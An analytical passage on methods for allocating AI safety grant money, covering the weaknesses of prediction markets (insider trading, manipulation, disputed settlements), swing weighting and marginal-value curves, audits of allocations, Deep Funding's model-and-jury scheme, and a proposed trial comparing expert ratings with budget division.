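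Insiders also have a reason to keep the price wrong while they are buying. According to the complaint against the Google engineer, the engineer bet that the singer d4vd would be the year's most searched person, even when the price implied almost no chance of this (Fortune, 2026). If the allegations are true, the engineer had internal data pointing to d4vd that the price did not yet reflect.

An employee who discovered a dangerous flaw could make more money by quietly buying contracts for a week than by reporting it at once. Other employees may follow company rules against trading, so the price would not reflect what they know. A low price is therefore weak evidence that people inside an AI company are not worried.

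Insiders can also drive other traders away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 10% chance. One trader in five already knows whether it will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. To break even, a dealer has to charge buyers 14.3 cents and pay sellers only 6.9 cents. An outside expert who thinks the chance is 12% has no reason to trade at those prices. A busy market can survive this better than one that depends on a few outside experts.

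Revealing inside information can also be dangerous. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a US Army master sergeant charged in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that the sergeant made about $410,000 from 13 Polymarket trades based on classified information about an operation in Venezuela. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, argues that such bets broadcast military secrets. Attackers could similarly learn from a sudden bet on a cyberattack that a serious, unfixed flaw exists.

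The defenders' argument is most convincing when the insider can't affect the event and nobody can misuse the information. A market on whether an AI model will reach a certain test score may meet both conditions, but a market on whether the model will help someone build a weapon meets neither.

### Traders who can cause or report the event

Hanke and Koppl (2026) argue in *Big Players ravage prediction markets* that prices work well for events nobody can influence, such as hurricanes, but should be doubted when a trader can also decide the outcome. AI companies decide when to release models, pause training or report accidents, which means many contracts about AI depend on a few people's choices.

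Bitcoin contracts provide the clearest evidence of tampering. In February 2026, Polymarket introduced a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute period. Dai and colleagues found that some traders bought contracts and then bought or sold Bitcoin itself in the last ten seconds to change the result. In periods the researchers classified as manipulated, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late trades went against it, compared with 1% of the time in normal periods.

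Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, mostly from ordinary traders. Dai and colleagues identified these accounts by their profits and could not observe their intentions. But the accounts made no money in the other periods, which is hard to explain by skill alone.

Tampering with an AI risk would be harder than moving the price of Bitcoin for a few seconds, but a contract that pays out after an attack still rewards someone for causing one. If the price starts at 5 cents and the automatic market maker's liquidity parameter, b, is $100, a trader can make at most about $300 from the market maker, or about $300,000 if b is $100,000. A larger subsidy therefore raises both the cost of faking a risk and the potential profit from causing the event.

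Bettors can find it easier to change the report that settles a market than to change the event itself. In March 2026 a military correspondent for The Times of Israel wrote that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) recounts that people had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about Iranian strikes, and that intercepted missiles did not count. Some bettors threatened to ruin or harm the reporter unless the report changed. An acquaintance of another journalist offered a share of the winnings for help changing it, but the reporter refused. A market that settles on an AI company's accident report would expose the staff who write it to similar pressure.

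### Disputes over settlement

Traders can also disagree about whether an event meets a contract's terms, even when they agree about what happened. In July 2025 Polymarket settled a contract on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, on which people had traded more than $200 million. It settled as "no", although several news outlets had called the president's jacket a suit. Contracts on AI risks would rely on terms such as "loss of control" and "caused by AI", which are much harder to define than "suit".

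blocmates' *The State of Prediction Markets* puts the current rate at 4 disputes per 10,000 markets. That offers little comfort to someone writing a question about AI risk, because most markets are about sports results and asset prices, which are easy to check.

Even a small chance of a wrong decision can distort a contract's price when the event is unlikely. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and the judges would always recognise it but would wrongly declare one 4% of the time when none had happened. A $1 contract is then worth 5 + (95 × 0.04) cents, or 8.8 cents. More than two-fifths of that price comes from the judges' possible mistakes rather than the risk of disaster. Naming a source, publishing example cases and appointing judges who hold no contracts all help, but they take staff time.

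### Defences and their costs

A subsidy is most useful when few people want to trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Polymarket replaced its automatic market maker with an order book, and that automatic market makers are worth their cost only while other traders are scarce. An obscure question about AI risk will probably always have few traders. A fund that can afford either one deep market or ten shallow ones should therefore choose the deep one and ask a panel about the other nine risks.

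Position limits stop one rich trader from setting the price, but also stop an expert from correcting it. Limits on money spent work especially badly for rare risks. If the liquidity parameter b is $100,000 and each person can spend $1,000, it takes 18 people to raise the price from 5 to 20 cents and 139 to bring it back down. A limit on the number of contracts is fairer because both moves require the same number. With a limit of 10,000 contracts per person, either move takes 16 people.

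Position limits also depend on identity checks, because otherwise one person can open many accounts, as in a Sybil attack on a matched fund. An exchange that knows its traders can investigate suspicious bets more easily. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) describes one such investigation. *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports the chief executive's argument that transparent trading helps expose insiders. But identity checks discourage people who would trade only anonymously, including employees who know something important but fear losing their jobs. A fund can avoid most of the cost of checking identities by inviting a few dozen known experts to trade, but it then misses information that other people have.

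Settling a contract on a price averaged over time makes brief price manipulation much less profitable. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling its five-minute Bitcoin contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. Dai and colleagues applied their method to the 79 days before the change and identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulation. In the 79 days after the change, the same accounts made about $8,000.

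A funder can average the market's own price in the same way. If someone holds a 5-cent price at 20 cents for one day, a 30-day average rises only to 5.5 cents. Averaging works much less well when manipulation has a lasting effect on the price. In the Manifold experiment, a 30-day average would have removed only about a quarter of the distortion. Averaging also delays the response to real news. If news raised the price from 5 to 20 cents halfway through the month, the average would reach only 12.5 cents by month's end.

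Finally, a funder can treat the price as one input to the decision. Suppose the fund in the example averages the 20% market price with a panel's estimate of 5%. It then acts on 12.5%, C gets $1.9 million instead of $2.6 million, and the loss of value falls from 5.5 to about 3. But the fund also gives the market price only half the weight when that price is right. It could instead investigate whenever the market and the panel disagree by more than a factor of two, and change no grants until it has found the reason. The applicant's $17 trade would then lead only to a few hours of investigation, and the fund would investigate an insider's genuine warning in the same way.

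## Combining the methods and checking the result

A funder can combine methods, using swing weighting for questions of value, forecasts for questions of fact, and marginal-value curves to see what the next dollar would do. The hypothetical $10 million fund can use all three in turn, then test whether its answer depends on something that shouldn't matter.

### Running the whole exercise

Before anyone reads a proposal, the fund decides who may set the trade-offs between harms. If it waits, people will know which weights help which applicants. A private donor can decide alone or ask people the donor trusts. A government spending tax money needs someone with a public mandate, such as ministers or a panel of citizens.

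That group uses swing weighting to set the weights, which compares the gap between the worst and best options on each criterion. This works for about a dozen people who can meet for a day. Several hundred people would do better with paired comparisons or quadratic voting, because neither needs a discussion. If the group splits into camps whose weights differ tenfold, the fund should stop looking for a common set of weights and give each camp its own share of the budget.

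Next, experts in a Delphi study forecast indicators that will settle within a year or two, such as reported losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks. A market is worth adding if a question settles soon, dozens of people want to trade and few of them could profit from a grant. For questions that won't settle for decades, reciprocal scoring at least rewards some effort. AI models may soon do much of this forecasting. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) quotes a commenter who already considers AIs "superhuman at forecasting". The fund could test this claim cheaply by scoring AI models on the same indicators as the experts.

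Evaluators then use the weights and forecasts to draw marginal-value curves, leaving out any line of work that would pay them or their employer. In a small field, this rule may exclude everyone who understands the work. If it does, the fund can ask outsiders to judge the work's value and use a reverse auction to find its cost. If there are hundreds of proposals, nobody can draw a careful curve for each, so the fund may need people to judge a sample and models to estimate the rest.

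How the fund should turn the curves into grants depends on why the evaluators disagree. If they share values but disagree about facts, the fund can put their curves on one scale and average them. If they disagree about values, the fund can split the bill, which gives each evaluator control of some of the money. Either way, the fund should audit the allocation before it pays any grants.

### Five ways to split the same $10 million

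The table lists the splits for the fund's three lines of work: A (biological and cyber attacks), B (loss of control) and C (false information). Ruth and Omar are the two hypothetical evaluators. The last two columns give the value of each split according to Ruth's and Omar's own curves, counting negative values as zero.

| Rule | A | B | C | Value to Ruth | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
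| In proportion to severity scores | $3.5m | $3.4m | $3.1m | 65.6 | 44.2 |
| Best by Ruth's curves | $4m | $6m | $0 | 74 | 20 |
| Best by Omar's curves | $0.4m | $4.4m | $5.2m | 47 | 52.8 |
| Splitting the bill | $2.67m | $3.33m | $4m | 60.7 | 48.4 |
| Averaging the curves | $2.5m | $4.5m | $3m | 66.1 | 45.9 |

The severity split assumes that money should follow the size of each harm and that every point on the panel's scale represents the same amount of harm. It does not account for how quickly each line runs out of good uses for money. Following Ruth or Omar alone assumes that one person is right about both facts and values. C gets either nothing or $5.2 million, depending on which of them the fund picks.

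Bill-splitting assumes that each evaluator is entitled to half the money, whereas averaging assumes that a unit of good on Ruth's curves equals a unit on Omar's. Averaging also counts B's benefit to both of them, so it gives B about $1.2 million more.

The severity split has a slightly higher total across the last two columns than bill-splitting, 109.8 against 109.1, but only by luck. The severity scores happen to give A and C amounts between what Ruth and Omar would choose, although B gets less than either wants. If Omar agreed with Ruth about everything, bill-splitting and averaging would both reach the best split, worth 74, while the severity split would still be worth 65.6.

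### Auditing the split

Suppose the fund averages the curves and plans to give A $2.5 million, B $4.5 million and C $3 million. The simplest check is to drop each participant in turn and repeat the calculation. C gets nothing without Omar and $5.2 million without Ruth. B gets at least $4.4 million in both cases, so B's grant is fairly secure, but C's depends on Omar's opinion. On a panel of a dozen, a reasonable rule of thumb is to distrust the ranking if removing one person changes which line comes first or moves more than a tenth of the budget.

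The fund should also split a category and see whether its total changes. If it splits A into separate lines for biological and cyber attacks, each with half the room for funding, the two together should still get $2.5 million. But evaluators who think about one line at a time may give each line the same curve they drew for all of A. A's total would then rise to $3.7 million, although nobody has learned anything new about attacks. Merging two categories tests for the same error in reverse.

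Scales need a similar check, because the examples and starting points organisers choose can anchor people's answers. In the earlier swing-weighting example, the panel started from deaths, and its weights made full protection of elections worth 250 lives. C came last with 25 points, behind A with 65 and B with 60. Suppose the organiser instead starts from elections and asks how many deaths would be equally bad, and the panel says 750. C then comes first with 50 points, ahead of B with 47 and A with 43. A panel that gives both answers doesn't yet have a usable weight. With a rating scale, the fund can give half the panel different examples for each level and compare the two halves' rankings.

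The next test is to move each input across its plausible range. If the true curve for B is half as high as both evaluators think, the best averaged split gives C $3.6 million, A $3.5 million and B $2.9 million. If it is twice as high, B gets $5.8 million, C $2.4 million and A $1.8 million. B moves from last place to first, so the fund shouldn't publish the order as a finding about which risk matters most. But it can still use the original split, because keeping it would lose only about 3% of the achievable value in either case.

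The hardest test compares past grants with later assessments, ideally by people who don't know who recommended what. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, would help, as would the Manifund pages that show who directed money to each project and why. If an evaluator's favourites did no better than their marginal choices over several dozen grants, that evaluator's curves deserve little weight.

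An assessment needs to cover more than a handful of grants, because a few successes can account for most of the value. In Manifold's *Austin's Scores*, which looks back at a round funded by investors, three projects accounted for almost all of the value. The scorer had first thought that one of them, the Base Rate Times, "looked like a scam". The assessment must also measure how much risk the grants reduced. *regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Manifund's review of its own grants, estimates a roughly tenfold return on money given to the AI testing organisation Apollo Research in 2023, based on what investors may have put into it in 2026. Investors' interest in a company is weak evidence that it has reduced risk.

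Gitcoin has tried a quicker check. In 2025 it invited data scientists to predict how one of its rounds would divide $1.5 million, before donors had given anything. They submitted 11 models in 36 hours. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the best had an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guesses. The retrospective suggests investigating any project that receives far more than the models predicted, in case of false accounts or a biased committee. But the models relied partly on how many donors a project had attracted in the past, so an excellent new project could also receive far more than predicted.

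### Deep Funding's models and jury

Deep Funding is the best working example of a hybrid. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) gives its supporters' slogan as "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". The scheme divides money among the thousands of open-source software projects that Ethereum, a blockchain network, depends on. That is far too many for a committee to assess, so submitted models generate proposed weights for every project, and a human jury judges a sample of comparisons.

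Jurors see two projects, pick the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is. If they say Q is worth four times as much as P, and R twice as much as P, the weights are 1/7 for P, 4/7 for Q and 2/7 for R. Real answers conflict, so the organisers take logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, and look for the weights that best fit all the answers, using a formula called Huber loss to limit the influence of extreme ones. They then score the entrants' models against comparisons that the entrants haven't seen. Two hundred grant proposals would make 19,900 pairs, but a jury would have to judge only a few hundred of them, because entrants who don't know which ones count must try to get them all right.

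In a 2025 trial, expert jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects. Entrants submitted 30 models, and the organisers divided the money using the winner's weights. They also ran a prediction market on what the jury would decide, in which traders bet more than $10,000. Of ten model builders subsidised to trade, five made a profit and three made small losses. The organisers put in about $44,000 to keep the market running and got about $38,000 back, so the market cost them about $6,000.

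For the next round, worth $350,000, the organisers decided to let market prices set the weights. Their progress report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, counted about 500 evaluations from 50 people but only $1,500 in trades, so each dollar traded was helping to direct more than $200 in grants. The winning model from the trial had set the opening prices for the 98 main projects, and with so little trading, the final weights could mostly repeat its estimates. The organisers also found that the weights depended on how much money they put into the market, since prices barely moved when they put in too much and swung wildly when they put in too little.

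The jury had problems too. Two jurors agreed about which project was more valuable 89% of the time when the projects were very different, but only 63% of the time when they were similar, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These figures come from only 28 and 60 pairs of projects. Jurors who thought for longer didn't give noticeably better answers.

The jurors also exaggerated. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median juror rated one project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. After the organisers combined this with the other answers, Solidity received about 25% of the funding. Recalculating the result with each juror left out in turn would have caught this.

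Niemerg built a new app for the jury, with AI-written summaries of each project and a suggested answer for each comparison. Jurors praised the summaries, but only about 20 people completed the process in three months, most of them because an organiser contacted them personally. Niemerg recommends that every project supply a juror before it can receive money. This would bring in people who know the software, but every juror would have a project in the competition.

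A more basic problem is that entrants earn money by predicting the jury's judgments, whether or not those judgments are right. One entrant, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, fitted a model using only the published comparisons. Another, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, dropped a measure of how much other software relies on each project because it was slightly negatively correlated with the jury's weights. This may have been sensible, since some important projects are finished products that no other software builds on. But if the jury had overlooked obscure but essential software, the contest would have rewarded entrants for making the same mistake.

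*Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta) argues that hiding the jurors' identities stops traders from betting on their biases. This works for a bias peculiar to one juror, but traders can still predict a bias that most experts share.

When software maintainers judge the smaller projects that their own software uses, the app shows them weights that an AI has already filled in. An entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* treated those weights as the strongest predictor of the jury's verdict, because most jurors would probably edit only a few. If so, comparing the models with the jury's verdict partly means comparing them with another model. The organisers could measure how much the AI's weights influence the jury by hiding them from a random half of the jurors.

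A few people still hold much of the power. A committee of three, including one of the round's operators, decides which evaluations count. Gitcoin's rules for the round also let an evaluator's judgement override the market if someone suspects manipulation. The operators also added Deep Funding's own software to the list of projects eligible for money. The organisers announced these choices openly, and the choices may all be reasonable, but they make the method less automatic than it sounds.

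David Gasquez, who won Gitcoin's 2025 prediction contest, asks in *Deep Funding* how anyone would know whether the system works. The organisers' only measure of success is agreement with the jury. He also asks why they don't skip the market and pay projects according to the jury's comparisons. Skipping the market seems right for a fund with three lines of work, because evaluators can judge all three themselves. Deep Funding is more promising for a fund with hundreds of small proposals, as long as the fund spends enough on the jury.

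### Track records on grantmaking.ai

Deep Funding's jurors are mostly unpaid and gain little from good judgement. Under grantmaking.ai's plan, reviewers of AI safety projects would instead get a public record, and those who consistently write good reviews may earn a grant budget of their own. The site's first $1 million round includes $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

Three named reviewers judged the applications, for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. At one point Manifund, which handles the payments, listed 18 paid grants worth $557,800 and eight pending grants worth $239,650. Public comments on Manifund show who recommended some of these grants, including at least six recommended by Gavin Leech. Grantees must publish brief quarterly updates, so anyone will be able to compare a recommendation with what happened next.

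A public record can still reward reviewers for writing well rather than for judging projects well, because readers can see at once whether a review is well written but may take years to find out whether the project did any good. Reviewers may also copy each other. One commenter suggested collecting private opinions before people read the discussion. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for the first round.

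The site could make the records much more useful by asking each reviewer for a prediction, such as a 70% chance that a team will release a working tool within a year, before showing them anyone else's. It should also follow up on rejected projects that found money elsewhere, so that reviewers can learn when they rejected a good idea.

### Who gets a say

Auctions, markets and donations give more influence to people with more money. In Deep Funding's market, the more money someone puts behind a model, the more it moves the weights. In AI safety, much of the donors' money also depends on the success of AI companies. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's largest funders, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, connects the next wave of funding to AI companies going public, which Anthropic has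 since done. Donors in this position may want safer AI and still hesitate to fund work that would slow those companies down.

The best case for letting donors and traders set priorities is that they lose their own money when they are wrong, and they can act without a committee's permission. Someone who spots a neglected danger can fund work on it tomorrow. This argument is strong when people spend their own money on research that harms nobody, but much weaker for decisions about which harms the public should tolerate, because a donor's wealth is no evidence of what other people value.

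Equal credits are one remedy. Organisers still have to decide who receives them, but they can publish the rule and apply it to everyone.

A panel can include knowledgeable people who have little wealth, and it can explain its decisions to the public. But whoever picks the members can largely determine the result. A fund can reduce this power by publishing a long list of qualified people and drawing the panel from it by lot. If 30% of the people on the list hold an unpopular view, a random panel of 12 would include none of them only about 1.4% of the time, and would give them a majority about 4% of the time. Someone still has to write the list, so the fund should let critics propose names for it.

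Members of the public, also chosen by lot, could decide the trade-offs between harms. They would need briefings, and whoever briefs them could steer them, so the fund should invite experts who disagree with each other to give the briefings. There is no reason to give everyone an equal say in the forecasts. People with better forecasting records should count for more, whether or not they are rich or were picked for a panel.

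### A trial of ratings against budgets

Funders could test whether dividing a budget improves experts' judgement by randomly assigning experts either to divide a budget or to rate proposals. Suppose a fund recruits 200 people who know AI safety research and have no stake in the applicants. It picks 40 proposals that each ask for $50,000, and gives each expert 14 of them, arranged as seven pairs of similar projects. Half the experts rate how much good each grant would do from 1 to 5. Each of the others divides $350,000, enough to fund half of their 14 proposals, to do as much good as possible.

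The fund should also tell a random half of each group that it will use their answers to allocate real money. This separates the effect of a limited budget from the effect of having grants at stake. If experts favour their own specialities more when money is at stake, they are probably exaggerating.

The first result would be available immediately. The fund matches each expert with another in the same group who saw the same proposals, and checks how often the two agree about which project in each pair deserves more. A coin toss can settle tied answers. If experts who give ratings agree 63% of the time, like Deep Funding's jurors on similar projects, about 340 comparisons in each group would give the fund an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 73% in another group. A group of 100 experts would provide 50 matches and 350 comparisons. The fund should recruit somewhat more, because answers from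 the same two experts are not independent.

Agreement doesn't prove that experts are right, so the fund would also need to compare their judgements with results. It could give all 40 projects their $50,000, for a total of $2 million, to learn how the ones the experts disliked turn out. Two years later, assessors who haven't seen the experts' answers would score what each project achieved. The fund should wait for these scores before distributing the money that depends on the experts' answers, since extra funding could make the favourites look better. With 40 projects, the correlation between a group's judgements and the later scores would have a standard error of about 0.16, so the trial could detect only a large difference in accuracy between the formats.

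The fund should decide in advance how to turn ratings into dollars, because a steep enough formula can turn nearly equal ratings into very unequal grants. If the experts who divided money agree no more often than those who gave ratings, and their favourites do no better, the fund can keep using ratings, which take less time.
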